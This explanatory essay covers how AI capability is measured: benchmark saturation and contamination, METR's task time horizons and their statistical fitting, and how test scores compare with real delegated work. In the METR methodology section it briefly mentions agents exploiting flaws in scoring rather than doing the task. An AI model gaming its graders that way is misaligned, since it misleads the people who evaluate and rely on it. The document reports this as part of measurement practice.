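Combining benchmarks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, was among the most difficult tests in the December 2025 paper. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a revised version. Near the top of a test, small differences in score correspond to large differences in the index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3, or nearly three months of progress at the recent rate. A few badly written questions could produce that one-point difference in score.

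An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, and someone has to decide what they cover. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a test on which the best model scores 12%. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. They argue that matching the test to each industry's share of the economy would be a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where very capable models are worth their cost. That may be the right choice for tracking the strongest models, but it makes the test a poor guide to how useful a model would be in an insurance office.

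Difficulty estimates are also least certain for hard tests. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the results all lie on the flat part of the curve, so a benchmark somewhat beyond current models produces much the same scores as one far beyond them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its difficulty estimates for the newest tests may be too high for this reason.

The conditions of a test can affect a score as much as the model does. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzle benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two set-ups. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness* (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. OpenAI's announcement gave the higher score. Both scores are correct, but anyone who wants to predict how the model will perform in their office needs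 to know which set-up is closer to their own.

*Contamination* happens when test questions and answers get into a model's training data, so it can recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the answers and can work out half of the rest. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, instead of 50%. If ARC-AGI were the only evidence, this would add about two points to the model's index value. If WeirdML were the only evidence, it would add five points, or more than four months of progress, because WeirdML has a gentler slope.

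Using many benchmarks helps to expose memorisation, because a model that has memorised one of them will do oddly well on it. Keeping questions secret helps too. Neither does much about companies that train their models on tasks very like those in the tests, which makes the models better at those tasks but may not make them better at anything else. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more. If so, those models are further behind the leaders than their index scores indicate. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, partly because developers can choose which of their own results to publish.

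Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade. A program can check a number or run code in seconds, whereas judging a business plan takes an expert, and experts may disagree. Easily graded tasks also suit *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Benchmarks therefore tend to test the kinds of work where training is most effective. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify as it did on Epoch AI's measures. Results on WeirdML suggest that something similar may be true even within coding. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI says recent training has not focused on.

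Even a well-made, uncontaminated test leaves out much of what makes a model useful. A test question comes with the necessary information and has a known correct answer. At work, somebody has to find out what the client wants, which of two spreadsheets is current, and why a colleague rejected the obvious solution last year. A wrong answer on a test lowers the score by the same amount whether the error is obvious or would take a week to discover, and the score doesn't reflect the time a person spends checking. Two models with the same index value can therefore be on opposite sides of a usefulness threshold.

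### Tying an index to outcomes

An index would be much more useful if its points corresponded to something people care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to make this connection using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. This gives the points a rough meaning, but time horizons are also based on test tasks, so it mostly links one kind of test to another.

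The same method could work with real tasks. On the job described in the previous section, a model had to succeed 69% of the time to be worth using. If success on that job followed the ARC-AGI curve, a model would cross the threshold at an index score of about 149. If success followed the gentler WeirdML curve, it would cross at about 155, roughly five months later at 14 points a year. Someone who knew the job's difficulty and slope could estimate in advance when AI would become useful for it, which adoption data wouldn't allow.

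Finding these thresholds would require results from models that partly succeed at the job. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee. If graded only as pass or fail, these results would show that the models fell short of the threshold but give little indication of how far short, just as it is hard to tell how difficult a benchmark is when every model scores zero. Grading how close each model came would give a better estimate of the distance. Continuous scores are therefore valuable for real work as well as for tests, provided that the graders are the people who would have to use the result.

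## How is the task time horizon measured, and what does it show?

A time horizon measures a model's ability in hours and minutes of human work, so unlike a capability index it has a unit that people already understand. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on test tasks that take people two hours. The agent may need much less time, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

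### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, takes about three seconds. Others include looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and writing a program that converts data between formats, given only examples (56 minutes). One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Each task is self-contained, and software can score the result.

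METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mostly uses experts' estimates.

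The people timed on these tasks are new to the project, which slows them down. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. By those ratios, someone who already knew the code might need 7 to 24 minutes.

Next, METR connects the model to tools and runs the resulting agent several times on every task. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now describes using six. Some tasks have graded scores, which METR converts to pass or fail using a pass mark based on human performance. Reviewers also look for runs where the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

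The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a person. The fit sets h and β to match the model's successes and failures as closely as possible, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. This is the same logistic curve as before, except that the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, because each doubling of task length divides those odds by e^β.

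### Reading the curve at 50%, 80% and 99%

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR gives a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so β × log₂(719/70) must equal ln 4, with both horizons in minutes. That makes β about 0.41. Rearranging the formula then gives the task length for any success rate:

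t = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

| Required success rate | Task length on Opus 4.6's fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

For Opus 4.6, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon about tenfold, and raising it from 80% to 99% shortens it another 220-fold, to 19 seconds. The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few failures at very easy tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model was unreliable at anything longer than 19 seconds.

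METR tested how much those failures matter by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, spreading it over too wide a range of task lengths. With a steeper curve, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. If we take 9 hours and 2 hours as the new 50% and 80% horizons, the 99% horizon becomes 3.7 minutes, nearly 12 times the original figure.

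METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. Attempts either all succeeded or all failed for 83% of model–task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent,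 but someone who learns which tasks a model can do may get much better than 50% reliability on those.

### How the horizon has grown

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, released six years later. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at about the same rate, every 204 days.

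In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The new estimates from METR included these:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
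| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The intervals are wide mainly because tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. A set that happens to contain easy tasks will raise every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

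But changing the tasks can also change the trend. Between the two versions of the test, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Raising the newer models' horizons and lowering the older ones' made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR. The figures in the table predate the correction, but the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

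By then, METR had few tasks left that the leading models failed. To find where a model's success curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly doesn't. The longest task in the set took about 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* said that much longer tasks were needed. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Although a time horizon has no theoretical maximum, the tasks used to measure it can saturate like any other benchmark.

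METR published longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These take people far longer than the original tasks, and models did worse on some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

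These figures fit reasonably well with the earlier ones. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about one 40-hour working week, the horizon doubled 1.7 times between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, or about once every four months. This is only a rough check, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

The estimates of the doubling time differ more than they may seem to, because growth compounds:

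| Estimate of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The seven-month doubling time is now mostly of historical interest. Every estimate for a period starting in 2023 or later shows considerably faster growth than the original trend, though the estimate for the period since 2024 is based on few models and should carry less weight than the others.

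### How reliable are the horizons?

Reasonable changes to the analysis can move a single model's horizon by hours. METR tried several on Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to them because its horizon was closest to the end of the task set:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
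| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Giving every model the same slope predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other methods did. Nearly all of the drop on private tasks comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. METR concludes that a few tasks can have a large effect on a model's horizon. Contamination seems an unlikely cause of the drop, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

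The adjustment for human times accounts for errors in task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose lengths are overstated. If a task really takes eight hours but an expert guessed 16, a model that completes it will seem more capable than it is. METR is very unsure how much this matters, and can't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

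Some adjustments raise the horizon. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and in the 2025 paper only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed more time, the average is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. We could reasonably say that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly a working day on these tasks, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to report to the minute.

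Doubling times are less sensitive than the horizons to errors or changes in the human times. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A constant error cancels out when we compare horizons. If every task took people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would be 2.3 times as long, and the ratio between any two horizons would stay the same. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, it would change our estimate of when models reached a given horizon by a little over four months. That is a modest error for a long-term forecast, though it could matter to a company that needs safeguards in place by a certain date.

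An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. If METR is right about one-hour tasks but its 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, an increase in the horizon from 1 to 16 hours would look like four doublings when it was really three. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months should then have been 4.8 months. ErnestScribbler raises an untested possibility with the opposite effect. If stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

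So the doubling time holds up well against errors in measuring how long people take, but less well when the tasks change. Moving to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

### Is every tenfold increase the same?

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's curve also treats the two rises as equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks by using the models' results to estimate how difficulty rises with human time.

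They found that difficulty barely rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but follows METR's assumption fairly closely outside that range. A model is therefore nearly as likely to succeed at a 30-minute task as at a 3-minute one. Once models could do the 3-minute tasks, they needed only a small improvement to move their horizon to 30 minutes, and a much larger one to get from there to 5 hours.

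Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than the best of METR's versions on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For some of these models, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's original confidence interval. This is good evidence that the early part of the chart is misleading about how much models improved, although Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

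They also calculated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's estimates almost exactly, and more closely than the time horizons they had calculated. So METR's chart may be a good record of general ability on these tasks even where the number of minutes is wrong. But the minutes are the main reason to prefer a time horizon to a capability index, so this is only a partial defence of the chart.

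The same problem could recur with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that, beyond the present range, tasks will keep getting steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. If week-long tasks were barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a modest improvement could multiply the horizon by five. If they were much harder, the horizon might stall even as models continued to improve.

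Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of text-based job tasks. In such fields, a model could double its horizon without becoming much more likely to succeed at any particular task.

### Does a time horizon mark a threshold?

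A time horizon is a continuous measure. People reading the chart choose thresholds such as one eight-hour working day, and nothing special happens to a model when it passes them. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or about 167 working hours, partly because new employees start to be productive after about that long. That reason is sensible, but it is based on companies and their staff, and someone with a different concern could just as sensibly choose a day or a year.

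The reader also has to choose a success rate, which can matter as much as the task length. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was already longer than an eight-hour working day. At 80%, its horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes and would have to double 2.8 times to reach eight hours, which would take ten months if the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months. The choice of success rate could therefore change the date when AI became able to do a day's work by most of a year.

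The horizon is still more practical than an index score because it is measured in time. Someone who knows that a job takes three hours can estimate a model's chance of success from its curve, but not from a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They can then use the delegation rule from earlier to compare this chance with the success rate they need.

Suppose someone misses one failure in five, and each missed failure adds a working day on top of the time to redo the task. For a ten-minute task with five minutes of prompting and checking, the model must succeed about 95% of the time to be worth using. Opus 4.6's fitted curve predicts a 93% success rate, so the person is better off doing the task by hand. For a 24-hour task with three hours of prompting and checking, the model only has to succeed 18% of the time, and the curve predicts 40%, so it is worth using.

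Opus 4.6 would therefore be worth using on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, but not on one that is 72 times shorter. A long task has more room for savings because checking takes up a smaller share of the time and a lost day matters less. The result would change if mistakes in the long task were harder to find or fix, which they often are. Still, it shows that a 50% or 80% time horizon is only one of the numbers needed to work out a usefulness threshold.

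The calculation also assumes that the person's work resembles METR's tasks. Naam (2026) disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are many times longer than those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work.

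## Does success on long test tasks carry over to real work?

A program can score METR's test tasks, but at work, the person who wanted the job done has to decide whether to use the result. Studies in which people judge the work find lower success rates for AI than automatic scoring gives. The size of the gap depends on the kind of work and on what the judges count as success.

### Would anyone use the result?

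In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with *holistic grading*, in which a person considers everything that matters about a piece of work. It tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which took people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR reviewed the code by hand, none of it was ready to merge. The agent often got the main functionality right but wrote too few tests, left out documentation or ignored the project's standards. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish each version that had passed.

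The agent never produced code that a project could merge unchanged, but it could still have saved time. If a developer finishes the 38% of tasks that pass, at 26 minutes each, and does the rest from scratch, at 78 minutes each, the expected time per task is 0.38 × 26 + 0.62 × 78, or about 58 minutes. That is about 20 minutes less than doing every task by hand, so the agent is worth using if prompting and checking take less than 20 minutes per task.

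In METR's 2026 study of SWE-bench fixes, the project maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly as new models came out, though METR considered this result only suggestive. If it is right, the automatic scores overstated how fast the models were improving as well as how able they were.

Two other tests go beyond software. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task took them about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional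 in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

In October 2025, the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. They include product animations, architectural plans and small video games. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

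These first results came out within about a month of each other, and the projects weren't much longer than GDPval's tasks, so most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce directly, whereas many of the freelance projects require specialist design software and the ability to judge whether the result looks right. In autumn 2025, an AI could do about as well as a professional on roughly half of day-long office tasks, but on almost no freelance design projects of similar length.

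GDPval's tasks are also easier than the same work would be in an office, because each comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model never finds out midway that the client wanted something else. An 83% score therefore means that the model usually matches a professional on prepared assignments, not that it could handle 83% of an office's assignments. The judging is also noisy, since human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

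The first two results describe models that are now more than a year old. But the gap between test scores and acceptable work remained in November 2026, when the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index fell short of the organisation's standard for an employee in Hong's tests. Epoch AI is one small research organisation with demanding standards, and a model can be useful to its staff without meeting them.

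### How often do agents finish the work people give them?

AI companies can also measure how well agents do on tasks that employees delegate to them at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most detailed source so far. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October, without anyone stepping in, its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

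We can turn these figures into rough time horizons using METR's logistic curve. If the typical task in each group lies at the geometric middle of its range, the first group takes about 2.8 hours and the second about 5.7. Drawing the curve through those two points gives these results:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
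| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones in the data. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, that month's implied 80% horizon would have fallen by more than half, to under six minutes.

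An agent with a 16-minute horizon may still be useful for substantial tasks, because few people need an 80% success rate on a three-hour task. The delegation rule from earlier gives the success rate they do need, again assuming that the person misses one failure in five and that each missed failure wastes a working day. A three-hour task needs a success rate of about 33% if prompting and checking take 20 minutes, and a six-hour task needs about 17% if they take 40 minutes. On these invented costs, neither kind of task was worth delegating in March, but both were by October. That change also holds for the three-hour task if checking takes twice as long, which raises the required success rate to 42%.

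The average combines types of work with very different success rates. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Checking a training run means monitoring whether a model is learning as expected, while inference code is the software that runs a finished model for its users. If those rates held for three-hour tasks with the costs above, an agent would be well worth using for the first job but not the second, though a company that looked only at the 46% average would delegate both.

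OpenAI researchers also delegated a different mix of tasks in October than in March. As The Rundown AI points out, the higher success rates could reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better agents. Moving work from inference coding to training-run checks would raise the overall success rate even if the agents stayed the same. But the success rates for those two jobs differ by 54 percentage points, so the share of training-run checks would have to grow by about 43 points to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. A shift that big in seven months seems unlikely, so the agents probably improved a lot. Better choices within each type of work could still account for part of the gain.

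### Naam's critique

Naam criticizes METR's chart by comparing the companies' own 80% horizons with METR-style horizons that he estimates for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). His estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he takes from the model card, or technical description, of Gemini 4 Argon. For the original version of AI 2027, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

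Naam also compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with that of the best models on the index as of 1 September 2026, which converts to 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two success rates above, which suggests that he has read OpenAI's data reasonably.

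Naam says the gap exists because benchmarks need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the mess of real work, even in computer science. OpenAI agrees there is a gap. Its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. People disagree about how big the gap is and what causes it.

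Naam lists three objections: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks employees delegate may be impossible.

The objection about the ECI has some merit. METR's figures put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about four and a half hours by September, a sixth of Naam's 26.7. The ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon would then be about 22 instead of 133. This is a rough comparison based on one model, and Opus 4.6 may not have been the best guide to the frontier. But it suggests that much of the size of the largest ratios comes from converting index scores into hours. A conversion error can't easily explain the factor of 33, because at about five ECI points per doubling, the conversion would have to be wrong by 25 points to remove that gap.

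Anthropic would also have to be about 18 months ahead of OpenAI, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at METR's latest rate. Yet the two companies' best public models have similar ECI scores. Anthropic could still be better at getting useful work out of its models, but Naam can't check this properly because Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, which he criticises.

### Impossible requests

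METR designs its tasks to have a solution, but real work can include impossible requests. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really in someone else's system, or to make a method work that never will. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon of any length, because it will fail more than 20% of the time.

A smaller share of impossible requests also makes a large difference. The next table repeats the calculation for OpenAI with an invented share of 15% in each group, and shows the horizons for the remaining 85% of requests.

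| Implied horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, every request possible | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 50%, leaving out impossible requests | 1 hour 5 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes |
| 80%, every request possible | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80%, leaving out impossible requests | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |

Leaving out the impossible requests makes October's 80% horizon about twice as long, and the horizon then doubles between March and October instead of growing by less than a third. Naam also argues that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. But we'd expect slow growth if a fixed share of tasks is impossible, even if agents are getting better at the rest. The 50% horizon, which this problem affects less, doubled every four to five months with or without the impossible requests, somewhat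 slower than METR's 3.6 months.

An employee who delegates an impossible task still loses time, so any estimate of how useful agents are should include these failures. An estimate of what agents can do should leave them out, because an expert given the same request would also have failed, although a good one might have noticed the problem sooner and said so.

### Whose hours?

METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's task lengths presumably reflect how long the work would take its own researchers, who know the code. This difference alone could explain most of the gap. On METR's own programming issues, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would take a newcomer between 1 hour and 3 hours 36 minutes.

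Naam's factor of 33 would then shrink to between about 2 and 7. If impossible requests halve it again, little or no gap may remain at the lower end of that range. The 5 to 18 range comes from very few tasks, so the gap may still be real. But we can't use the ratio of 33 to measure how much worse agents perform at work than on tests, because the two horizons may measure human time in different units.

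I think Naam is right about how people should use the chart. Someone who reads that AI has a horizon of many hours will think of hours at their own job, which they know well, and expect too much. He is less convincing when he concludes that the chart is wrong about ability, because a measure can be accurate for freelancers who have never seen the code and still mislead the people who wrote it.

A constant difference in familiarity, like any constant error in the human times, would change the length of the horizon but not its doubling time. So if better data showed that horizons inside companies grow much more slowly than METR's, such a difference couldn't explain the slower growth. That finding would be stronger evidence for Naam's view than the size of the gap today.

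### Choosing tasks and defining success

Horizons based on usage can also be longer than METR's. The January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude, estimated success rates for tasks of different lengths. Among business customers who connect to Claude through their own software, success fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In Claude's chat app, success fell to 50% at about 19 hours. Most of this usage involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had measured a 50% horizon of about two hours.

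The chat figure is so high partly because people can split a long job into steps and correct Claude after each one. They also choose which tasks to bring, and few will keep giving Claude a kind of task it has repeatedly failed. Finally, Claude itself estimated both how long the tasks would take a person and whether it had succeeded, and a model can overlook its own mistakes. METR's agents, by contrast, get no help, can't choose their tasks, and have to satisfy a scoring program.

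The choice of tasks can also push success rates down as agents improve. Suppose a researcher gives an agent only one-hour tasks, and it completes 80% of them. A better agent completes 95%, so the researcher starts giving it harder tasks as well, and its overall success rate falls to 80%, the same as the first agent's, even though it is much more useful. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this effect, because tasks of the same length can vary a lot in difficulty.

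The data also leave out work that nobody could put into a request. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to become able to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving humans with the essential but hard-to-formalise work in between. If so, success on delegated tasks could approach 100% while a large part of the job still needed a person. For example, a researcher might spend the morning deciding which experiment to run and ten minutes asking an agent to run it, but only the request would count as a delegated task.

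Even for the same task, companies define success differently. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that the agent finished without an *intervention*, meaning a human correction or instruction during the work. In the six months before OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. If the unaided success rate over that period was about 24%, halfway between the March and October figures, the success rate including tasks completed with help must have been above 48%.

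Success with help is often the better measure of whether an agent is worth using. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent and avoids six hours of work gains almost as much as one whose agent needed no correction. Unaided success matters more for judging whether agents could work overnight or in large numbers, because the time people have for corrections would then limit how much gets done. A company that wants to know both should report the success rate with and without help, and the minutes of help each task needed.

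### Work that needs judgment

An agent can usually get feedback, such as an error message, while it works on METR's tasks or on most tasks that people delegate. An agent that has to choose a research question may get no useful feedback for months. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to such work.

METR had already seen signs of this difference in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model did very well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although its tests hadn't been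 hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tests judgment more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that, on the first of these tasks, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar marks a competent design rather than one METR would want to run. A design can be clear and workable but test something METR already measures or doesn't care about. On that reading, the models have improved considerably but have not yet produced an evaluation that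 METR's staff could use.

A few failures also can't show that a model is below the usefulness threshold, because the threshold is very low for some judgment tasks. If a researcher needs 40 hours to design an evaluation and one hour to read a model's proposal, the model would be worth consulting even if only one proposal in 40 were good enough to use. A model with a 5% success rate would be at twice that threshold, but it would still have about a 36% chance of producing no good proposals in 20 attempts. Ruling out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence would take 59 failures in a row, which a researcher would need 59 hours to read.

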